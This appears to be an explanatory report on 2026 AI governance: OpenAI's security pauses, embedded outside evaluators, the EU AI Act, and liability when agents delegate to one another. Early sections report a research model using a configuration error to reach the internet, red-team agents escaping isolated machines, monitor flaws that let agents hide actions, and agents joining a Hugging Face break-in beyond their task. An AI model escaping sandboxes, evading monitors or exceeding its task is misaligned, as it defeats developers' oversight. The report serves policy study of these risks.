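| From 7 August | Internal Astra work below the new security standard | Many jobs were still on hold on 18 August |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned training run | It restarted once new requirements were in place |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of the most capable models | They resumed after OpenAI had repaired newly found flaws |

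The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environment. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, they escaped from isolated machines, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI patched the flaws and tightened the network. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. Routes that are harder to use, or that the monitors would detect, may still exist.

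The public learned only on 23 October that training had restarted three weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new set-up as an offline world, in which models train and take tests without a live internet connection. A day before the public learned of the restart, METR and Redwood Research had published weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

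### Reasons to hurry and reasons to wait

A developer that delays a release can lose customers and investors. OpenAI's revenue had passed $40 billion a year by August as it prepared for a stock-market listing, according to The Business Times. The day after the news about GPT-6.1, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. OpenAI therefore withheld a model when a new product would have been useful to it. In November California sued the company, alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, who counts 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, and OpenAI's own pauses are some evidence against the claim about its culture.

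Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for legal controls and a slower pace of AI development. In a June essay, summarised in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he called for compulsory tests by qualified outsiders and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as aviation regulators inspect aircraft. He published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, after researchers had left Anthropic and publicly warned of existential danger. In it, he proposed starting with independent evaluators inside the companies, then coordinating across the industry and later between countries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly agreed.

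Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February and called for a slower pace in September. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic objected to stopping while others continued. They also leave it free to continue until others agree.

People who want a slower pace can point to the September pause, when OpenAI found within 11 days escape routes it had not known about, in systems where it had been training its strongest models. Critics of a slowdown reply that delay also harms people. OpenAI argues that defenders need capable models to find flaws before attackers do, and a defender who has to wait for access may find them too late. President Trump objects on economic grounds. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes him as unwilling to impede an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market, and quotes his praise for the companies'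 "tremendous self-policing".

A slowdown across several companies needs some way to bind them. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, sets out four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, or share one auditor and all pause if any of their models fails its tests. In the fourth, the law would require both the tests and the pause.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker than most of these. Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls and an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duty, so a court cannot enforce it if a company hires a weak auditor or ignores a strong one. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. It can still have some effect because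 companies could be embarrassed for breaking it, and OpenAI cited it when announcing its evaluators in November.

### Inside the company

Internal deployment gets the least outside scrutiny, because it involves no customers, journalists or rival researchers who might notice a fault. An internal model may also have more access to sensitive systems than any customer would give it. The Hugging Face break-in came from internal deployment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the finished model could not have caught the break-in, because the agents acted much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, adds that much of the risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use.

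Before the break-in, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs that it considered most dangerous, and left out some others that used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as Sol. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it expects the near-term risk of sabotage to be highest inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and the evidence about their safety. It expects that the risk may later extend to governments.

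A safety case for an internal system would give outsiders specific claims to attack. The claims that Apollo is examining at OpenAI show what one might contain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them:

- Training did not reward models for subverting control.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

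The last claim supports the two before it. If a model can plan sabotage without leaving readable signs, clean test results and internal records are much weaker evidence. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can try to provoke bad behaviour, but can't check the training data or the monitoring records.

METR, an outside organization, had earlier seen part of this material for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was about to release anything. The companies decided which private information METR could publish.

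An embedded evaluator goes further by working inside the company for weeks or months. Anthropic started first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. OpenAI named its first four evaluators a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares three of the arrangements, using details from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* by Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory.

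| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, under way by mid-October | Internal tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic can ask to remove narrow categories, such as customer data, but can't block a report |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, though not because a finding is unfavourable |
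| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, and selected alignment tests | No results about internal-only models |

METR will also work at OpenAI, looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and setting its own priorities within that run. The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, studies what happens inside models. It shares its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

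OpenAI's arrangements fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Transluce calls its own access "not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

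In October OpenAI also fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators, and outsiders often learn where to look from employees' informal remarks.

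"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of inspectors, who work from decades of established procedure. Those inspectors also have a regulator behind them, whereas Anthropic can carry on even if METR publishes a damning report.

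Evaluators also need funding, but those who depend on a developer's fees have a reason to be lenient. Transluce is accepting no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and office space. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

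Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will give its full findings, including any about models that OpenAI uses only internally, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It plans a broader assessment in early 2027, but the two sides have not yet settled the terms.

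## What must a developer or a business do by law before putting agents to work?

A law still binds a company that withdraws a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did in February. The broadest law on the subject is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. It also covers companies outside the EU if they sell an AI system or model there, or if people there use the system's output. EU lawmakers wrote it before agents were in wide use, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents meet the Act's definition of an AI system. Companies usually assess their own compliance, without needing official approval before they sell.

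### Model provider, system provider and deployer

The Act divides its duties among three roles. A *model provider* supplies the underlying language model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A *system provider* turns a model into a product and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation, such as a bank or an employer, that uses the product under its own authority. One company can have more than one role.

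The EU AI Act has placed duties on model providers since August 2025. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft.

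A Code of Practice explains how to meet these extra duties. Signing it is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that follows it complies with the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. Signatories must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must test a model with tools attached, as it would work inside an agent, and consider whether it might collude with other AI systems. If a risk is unacceptable, they must restrict or withhold the model. The companies' own safety frameworks contain similar rules, but a regulator can check whether signatories follow the Code's rules.

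Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model and require the provider to restrict or recall it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

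The strictest rules apply to what the Act calls high-risk uses. The EU has postponed these rules because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. The current dates below come from Legal 500 and from *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

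| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for model providers; duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material; marking of AI-made content by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
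| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts |

A high-risk system already in use on the relevant date is generally exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. This could matter a great deal for agents, because developers often replace an agent's underlying model within months. The Act doesn't specify whether replacing the model counts as a significant change.

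### An assistant that starts to screen job applicants

Suppose a software company sells an orchestrator that manages people's diaries, email and travel. None of these uses is in Annex III. The company must make sure that people the orchestrator contacts know they are dealing with an AI system. The model provider has the duties described above. Someone who uses the orchestrator only in private life is not a deployer and has no duties under the Act.

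The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November, may soon cover the assistant's purchases too. It would let consumers decide whether to confirm every contract an agent proposes, only some of them, or none. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) notes an exception for conflicts of interest. If a seller pays the agent's provider to propose a contract, the agent would have to disclose this and wait for confirmation, whatever the consumer chose earlier.

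Now an employer gives the same orchestrator 400 CVs and asks for the ten best candidates. Annex III covers hiring, so this will be a high-risk use from December 2027. Other laws already apply, including the EU's data protection rules, which restrict decisions about people based solely on automated processing.

An employer can't avoid the high-risk rules by having a person make the final choice. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a use counts as high-risk. Narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt, as long as the system doesn't profile people. For example, a program that writes a job description from a recruiter's requirements would be exempt, but one that works out the requirements itself would not, because those requirements affect who gets the job.

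Dividing the work among subagents doesn't avoid the rules either. A subagent that only converts CVs into a common format might be exempt if it worked alone. But the draft treats linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, so the exemption for individual parts doesn't apply. A subagent that only books interview rooms could probably stay outside the rules, since its work is separable and doesn't affect who is chosen.

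Who counts as the provider depends largely on how the software company describes its product. If its manuals, contracts and advertising present the orchestrator as suitable for all kinds of office work, the European Commission would treat hiring as one of its intended uses, even if the terms of service disclaimed it. DLA Piper (2026) notes that many providers of general-purpose AI advertise their products for human resources and recruitment. If the software company has clearly and consistently excluded hiring, an employer that uses the orchestrator for hiring changes its purpose and becomes the provider. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs.

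| Duty from December 2027 | If the software company presents the orchestrator as fit for any office work | If it clearly excludes hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks, check data for bias, write the documentation, design for human oversight, assess compliance and register the system | Software company | Employer |
| Explain the orchestrator's known limits and failures | Software company | Nobody has to |
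| Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, keep logs and inform applicants | Employer | Employer |

The "Nobody has to" in the table comes from the Omnibus. It requires a system's original provider to give a new provider documents, information on known failures and technical access, unless the original provider clearly specified that customers should not adapt the system for a high-risk use. An employer that does so anyway takes on a provider's duties without any right to the original provider's documents. The model provider must still supply general information about the model.

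Article 14 requires the provider to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. In this example, the provider might offer a screen that shows why the orchestrator rejected each of the 390 other applicants, a way to put any of them back on the list, and a stop button that also stops the subagents.

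Halfway through the job, the orchestrator calls another firm's agent, which runs background checks and returns a risk score for each applicant. If that firm sells its agent for this purpose, it is also the provider of a high-risk system. The orchestrator's provider probably has to include the outside agent in its risk management, since the draft guidelines treat the combination as one system.

The employer is very likely the deployer of both agents, even if nobody on its staff knew about the second one. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), the Commission's final guidelines on transparency define a deployer as whoever takes responsibility for deciding to use a system and for how it is used, even without technical control over it. The guidelines cover a different part of the Act but use the same term.

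The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and a supplier whose tools or AI systems become part of it, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs. When an orchestrator picks an outside agent in the middle of a job, there is no time to negotiate an agreement, so a careful provider would limit the orchestrator to suppliers that have already signed one. The Act gives a wrongly rejected applicant no right to sue, so compensation depends on other laws.

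### How well the Act fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act treats AI as a finished product with a stable purpose, and that agents are neither finished nor stable in purpose. Their argument is stronger about what happens once an agent is at work than about how the Act classifies it beforehand.

Critics object that the EU AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, while an agent's risk depends on the tools and permissions it is later given. They cite a study in which experts could not clearly classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. That study dates from March 2023, before the Act's text was final. The Commission's draft guidelines have since partly addressed the objection. Under the draft, a general-purpose system is presumed to be meant for high-risk uses unless its provider consistently excludes them, and linked agents are assessed together. The Commission must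 also review the list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. In *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), Secure Privacy expects the final guidelines by the end of the year.

The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, consistent and robust. Accuracy is fairly easy to measure when a program reads dates from a CV, but harder when an agent shares out limited housing aid, because there may be no single correct answer to compare its decision with. The robustness requirement is more useful for agents, since it requires resilience to errors that arise from contact with other systems, and a regulator could apply that to groups of agents. But the Act's examples of robustness measures are backups and fail-safe plans, which help when a part breaks down but not when every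 part works and the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted.

Providers must also manage risks throughout a system's life, which suits agents better than a single test before sale. But this duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by informing users. Many problems with agents come from the setting they work in, which the provider may know little about.

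Article 14 assumes that a person can follow what a system is doing and stop it in a safe state. But an agent may act too quickly for anyone to follow, and stopping it doesn't undo what it has already done, such as sending 390 rejection emails. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the deployer has no clear duty to use the oversight measures that the provider must design. This is probably overstated, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, and Article 13 requires those instructions to describe the oversight measures. An employer that ignored the measures would therefore have a weak defence.

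They are more convincing when they say that the Act requires relatively little of deployers, who have the most control over an agent in daily use. Public bodies and companies that score people's credit must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using an agent, but most private employers need not. Deployers that must do the assessment update it when circumstances change, but an agent's behaviour can change without anyone noticing.

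The rules for model providers are the best evidence that the Act can adapt. Gardhouse and colleagues call the Code of Practice's approach to unreliable agents "comparatively comprehensive and adaptive" because it requires repeated assessments, realistic tests and outside evaluators. But they doubt that the usual safeguards will stop a patient attacker. A filter that can block one dangerous request may miss a dangerous task that someone has split into harmless-looking steps for several agents.

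Information can also get lost between companies. A model provider must explain its model's abilities and limits to the companies that build on it, but the Act doesn't settle how much detail those companies can demand. A provider must report a serious incident if it can establish a causal link to its system, which is difficult when the model, the tools and the settings belong to different companies. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body collect the information each company must already supply.

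The AI Office may not have the staff for this. In late 2025 it had 125 employees in six units, some of which do not work on enforcement. Gardhouse and colleagues estimate that it pays senior technical staff between $52,000 and $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at UK AISI and $200,000 to $340,000 at METR. The Omnibus has added to the Office's work by putting it in charge of AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The Office therefore supervises OpenAI's own agents, while a national authority normally supervises another company's agent that runs on an OpenAI model.

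### US states, Singapore and China

California and New York regulate large developers, whatever their customers use the agents for. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to an April report by the legal news service Mondaq.

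Under this approach, no one has to decide in advance what an agent is for. Gardhouse and colleagues object that it may miss very capable agents from smaller companies. The approach also puts no duties on the employer in the example above. Neither state's act sets rules for delegation between agents, although California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

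Illinois SB 315 provides for yearly audits of developers. An audit can show whether a company follows its published framework, which the company's own disclosures can't establish. But OpenAI released both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in 2026, so customers could easily start using a new model before the yearly audit.

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It covers all organisations that use agents in the country, whether they build or buy them, and it discusses systems in which several agents work together. The employer in the example would therefore get more relevant advice in Singapore than in California. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

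Three Chinese agencies issued a policy document on agents on 8 May. Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) reports that it covers security, technical standards and adoption by industry. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes it as high-level opinions that prepare for regulation, so it probably creates few direct duties for companies yet. According to a personal blog, AppSec Adventures' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), the document recognises coordination among several agents as one of the differences between agents and chatbots. China also has binding rules for particular services, including rules on human-like AI that took effect on 15 July. The South China Morning Post reported before that date that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents.

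### Products for both civilian and military customers

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption, in Article 2(3), applies regardless of who carries out the work, so it covers private contractors as well as ministries. The Act's preamble justifies it on the grounds that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that international law is a more suitable framework for military activity, including the use of lethal force.

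The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. Suppose a company sells an orchestrator that searches large numbers of documents for links between people. An intelligence service can use it for national security without following the Act. The police can't, because the exemption doesn't cover law enforcement, and using it to profile suspects in an investigation is a high-risk use. If the company sells the product to both, the product has to comply with the Act, although the intelligence service's own use remains exempt.

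The company could instead build a separate version for the intelligence service alone, and that version would be exempt. But if the police later used it, even temporarily, the Act would apply, and they would have to make sure it complied. A company that serves both markets therefore has a reason to keep the two versions apart, or to build one product to the civilian standard from the start.

The EU AI Act's military exemption mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models. A model sold to the general market in the EU must therefore still meet the Act's documentation and testing rules even if an army buys it. The Act does not regulate what the army then builds with the model for purely military use.

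## Who is responsible when one AI system delegates to another?

The EU AI Act sets out what companies must do before anything goes wrong, but a person who loses money through an agent's mistake needs other law to get it back. Suppose a tenant asks company X's assistant to pay an $8,000 deposit on a flat. The assistant, an orchestrator, picks company Y's payment agent from an online directory. Y's agent asks company Z's agent for the landlord's bank details. Z's agent returns an account number with a note that the match is only probable. Y's agent ignores the note and sends the money to a stranger, who empties the account.

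Nobody at X, Y or Z chose this combination of agents or knew about the payment. Each company can also blame another. Z's agent gave a warning, X's agent picked a supplier that makes payments, and Y's agent paid the account it had been given.

### Agency law

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, US law recognises actual authority, which the principal gives to the agent, and apparent authority, which exists when the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider reasonably to believe that the agent may act. An AI agent can't be an agent in this sense, because it isn't a person or organisation with legal capacity. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) therefore uses agency law as a guide to the problem rather than applying it directly.

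Courts can still treat what the software does as the company's own act. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, an "electronic agent" can form a contract if its action is legally attributable to the person whom the contract would bind. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). X would probably also fail if it argued that its assistant was responsible for its own actions.

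The position of Y and Z is less clear. A human agent may normally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency, and is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. By analogy, X would be responsible to the tenant for what Y does. But X has very little control over Y's agent, and a court might see Y as an independent contractor, in which case X would not automatically be liable for Y's mistakes.

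Srinivasan, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that the chain of authority breaks when an agent delegates to another company's agent without a human decision. The argument is probably too strong for X, which authorised such choices in general by selling a product that chooses other agents. It is more convincing for Z, which neither X nor the tenant had heard of. If liability depends on how much control a company has, as it often does in agency law, companies also have a perverse incentive to control their agents less.

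A person's permission to use a service may not extend to the AI systems that act for them. Baker McKenzie describes a case in which an online marketplace sued the developer of an AI agent that used customers' accounts. A US district court doubted that the agent automatically had the customers' right to enter the site and ordered the access to stop, but the order is on hold during an appeal.

### Negligence

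To prove negligence, the tenant would have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her loss. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, distinguish negligent selection, where a company picks an unsuitable agent without checking it, from negligent supervision, where it fails to watch or limit the agent. They expect an orchestrator's choice of other agents to fall under supervision. How much supervision is reasonable depends on the risk. An agent that designs a public library and orders the materials needs more supervision than one that books a holiday. Letting an assistant send $8,000 through any supplier in a directory, with no check on the recipient, looks careless.

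Causation is harder to prove. The messages between the agents may be the only evidence of what went wrong, and Srinivasan reports that companies typically don't log them. Courts may still infer carelessness from the harm itself if a system is too opaque to examine. If they can't separate the companies' contributions, they may hold each company liable for the whole loss (*joint and several liability*).

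Suppose the fair shares are 50% for X, 30% for Y and 20% for Z, and Z is bankrupt. If each company owed only its own share, the tenant would get $6,400. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $8,000 from X or Y, and X and Y must cover Z's $1,600 between them. A simpler rule would make X pay for everything because it runs the orchestrator, but Gabison and Xian object that this gives the makers of subagents no reason to improve them.

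The tenant also faces a difficulty unrelated to AI, because many US courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, where nobody was hurt and no property was damaged.

### Product liability

The maker of a defective product is often liable even if it took care, a rule known as strict liability. In the US, an injured person can sue any company in the supply chain. But for services, the injured person usually has to prove negligence, and whether software counts as a product or a service depends on the facts of each case.

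The *component parts doctrine* divides liability between the makers of parts and the company that assembles them. A part's maker is liable if the part is defective, or if the maker substantially helped build it into the finished product and this caused the product's defect. Otherwise the assembler is liable for how the parts work together. The doctrine is easy to apply to a car, because the manufacturer chose every supplier and tested the finished car.

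In the tenant's case, the warning got lost between two agents, so a court might well look for an assembler. But X never specified Y's agent, and the assembly happened in seconds, in the middle of the job. Srinivasan thinks courts will struggle to decide whether X is the assembler. One could reasonably argue that it is, because X's product did the assembling. But Y's agent brought in Z's, so Y might be an assembler too.

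### Contract

The clearest answer is often in the contract, and it tends to favour the supplier. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual terms for businesses that buy agents. Suppliers provide the software "as is" and take no responsibility for its accuracy. They exclude liability for lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, and cap any remaining liability at the fees the customer has paid. They may promise to cover some copyright claims by outsiders, but usually not claims about what the agent did. The customer also takes on responsibility for complying with the law.

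Suppose X refunds the tenant and then tries to recover the money from Y. If X has paid Y $300 in fees and Y's terms cap liability at that amount, X bears the other $7,700. The tenant has a contract only with X. Consumer law may override some of X's terms, but she can't rely on a promise that Y made to X.

Clifford Chance advises companies on such contracts, so it has a financial interest in raising concerns about them, but its advice is sensible. A large customer can ask for a higher liability cap, cover for the agent's actions, access to logs and the right to suspend the agent. A small customer that buys a standard product usually has to accept the supplier's terms, and its best protection is to give the agent less authority.

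Contracts would work better if every company in the chain agreed in advance how to share losses. Gabison and Xian recommend this, partly because courts find it hard to divide responsibility for harm. Such an agreement is practical when a company works with a fixed list of suppliers, but not when its orchestrator (the AI system that delegates the work) finds a new supplier during a job.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

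Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue in defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The bill's author called the measure "a simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

The change is limited, because the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defence, and the tenant must still prove every part of her claim. Business groups feared that the bill would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Legislators amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences remain, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and show that someone else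 was at fault.

Srinivasan complains that the rule doesn't specify which company loses the defence when systems from three companies, X, Y and Z, interact. The wording seems broad enough to cover all three, since each developed or used AI that allegedly contributed to the loss. But X can still blame Y, and Y can blame Z, because the rule leaves open how to divide the fault.

X can't argue that its orchestrator acted on its own, but it might escape liability in a similar way by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the orchestrator's choice. Kolt questions whether the usual rule limiting liability to foreseeable harm suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. A court could avoid the problem by defining the harm broadly. Anyone who sells a payment assistant can foresee that it will sometimes pay the wrong person, even if nobody could foresee the particular payment in dispute.

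Srinivasan proposes a legal duty to log every handoff, a verifiable identity for each agent, and rules for dividing liability between companies. One option is to presume that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. That would help the tenant most, because she could sue the one company she knows, and X would have to produce the logs.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

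Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product, including when it runs in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Member states must put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness. According to EUbusiness, a court may accept proof that the defect or the link is likely if proving it fully is excessively difficult. This could help a great deal when the evidence is in three companies' computers. But the Directive covers only certain kinds of damage, and only to natural persons. The table applies these limits to the tenant, assuming that an agent was defective and caused the loss.

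| What happened | Can she claim under the Directive? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The money went to the wrong account | No | Purely financial loss is not enough |
| An agent deleted her family photos, and she had no backup | Yes | Private data count, including the cost of restoring them |
| An agent deleted files that she also used for work | No | The Directive excludes data with any professional use |
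| An agent turned off the heating, and a burst pipe ruined her furniture | Yes | Damage to property counts |
| An agent rejected her job application because of bias | No | Discrimination alone is not enough |

The tenant would therefore have to rely on other law, such as contract law, to recover her $8,000. The job applicant in the previous section would have to rely on the rules against discrimination.

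If an agent destroyed her photos, the next issue would be which companies count as manufacturers of what. Under the Directive, another company's component is within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to its integration, or presents it as part of the product. A manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible or by failing to forbid it. X could be liable for defects in Y's agent if it had approved the agent for use with its assistant. But if the orchestrator found Y in an open directory, X could argue that it had never consented.

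This gives X a reason not to vet its suppliers, though a careful company should. The Directive may partly address this problem. According to the European Parliament's summary, a court judging whether a product is defective must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that connect to it. An orchestrator that gives dangerous permissions to unknown agents might therefore be defective itself, whether or not X approved those agents.

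Z might not be liable at all if Z were a volunteer who gave the code away outside any business. A company that built the code into a commercial product would then be liable for its defects.

### Why the usual ways of controlling an agent may fail

Liability should make companies more careful, but it can't reduce harm much if they have no good way to control their agents. Kolt compares the difficulty of controlling agents to the *principal-agent problem* in economics, which arises when one party acts for another but has different aims or better information.

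Hidden information is also a problem with AI agents. A buyer can't easily tell beforehand whether a general assistant is fit for a specialised job, or afterwards whether it did the job well. A human agent must disclose facts that the principal would want to know, but this duty is hard to apply to an AI agent because researchers can't yet reliably establish what it "knows".

Agents also need discretion, since no instruction covers everything. The tenant didn't specify which services the assistant could use, or how certain it had to be of the account number. A human agent has to interpret an instruction as the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes ask. Developers could train AI agents to ask more often, but every question reduces the benefit of delegating.

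The third difficulty is loyalty. Kolt finds limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. Even without such interests, they may serve the company that built them instead of the person using them. For example, the same company might run both the buyer's and the seller's agents in a negotiation. Delegation makes this worse because it is unclear whether a subagent should report only to the orchestrator or also to the person at the start of the chain. If Z's agent had been able to warn the tenant directly, she could have stopped the payment.

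Employers deal with such problems partly through bonuses and penalties, but AI agents don't by default care about money or prison. A developer could try to make them care, but an agent that wanted money for itself would have the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Kolt adds that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence, which rewards can't fix. The break-in at Hugging Face in July fits that description less well, because many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

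People have limited attention for monitoring, and AI monitors have the shared blind spots described earlier. People also can't easily check a system that is supposed to do the job better than they can. Even when monitoring finds a problem, someone still has to stop it.

Kolt suggests placing liability on those who could have prevented the harm and have the resources to repair it. In the tenant's case, Y could have prevented this loss most easily, by making its agent stop when a match was uncertain. X could have prevented a wider range of losses by limiting the directory and checking recipients. Splitting the loss between them seems fairer than charging it all to either. Z, whose agent gave the warning, should probably pay the least.

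Kolt also considers holding specialised agents to a stricter standard of care, as human experts are, which would affect Y. He warns that this could discourage rich developers from making such agents and leave the work to companies with fewer resources for safety.

### Can there be harm for which nobody is to blame?

A court can order X to pay without finding that anyone there behaved badly. Whether anyone deserves blame is a separate, moral question. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that for some harms caused by learning machines, nobody does. His argument runs roughly as follows:

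1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A learning machine follows rules that it picked up from experience and that its makers did not write.
3. Its makers and operators therefore can't always predict or control what it does.
4. The machine isn't a moral agent, so it can't be responsible either.
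5. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm it does.

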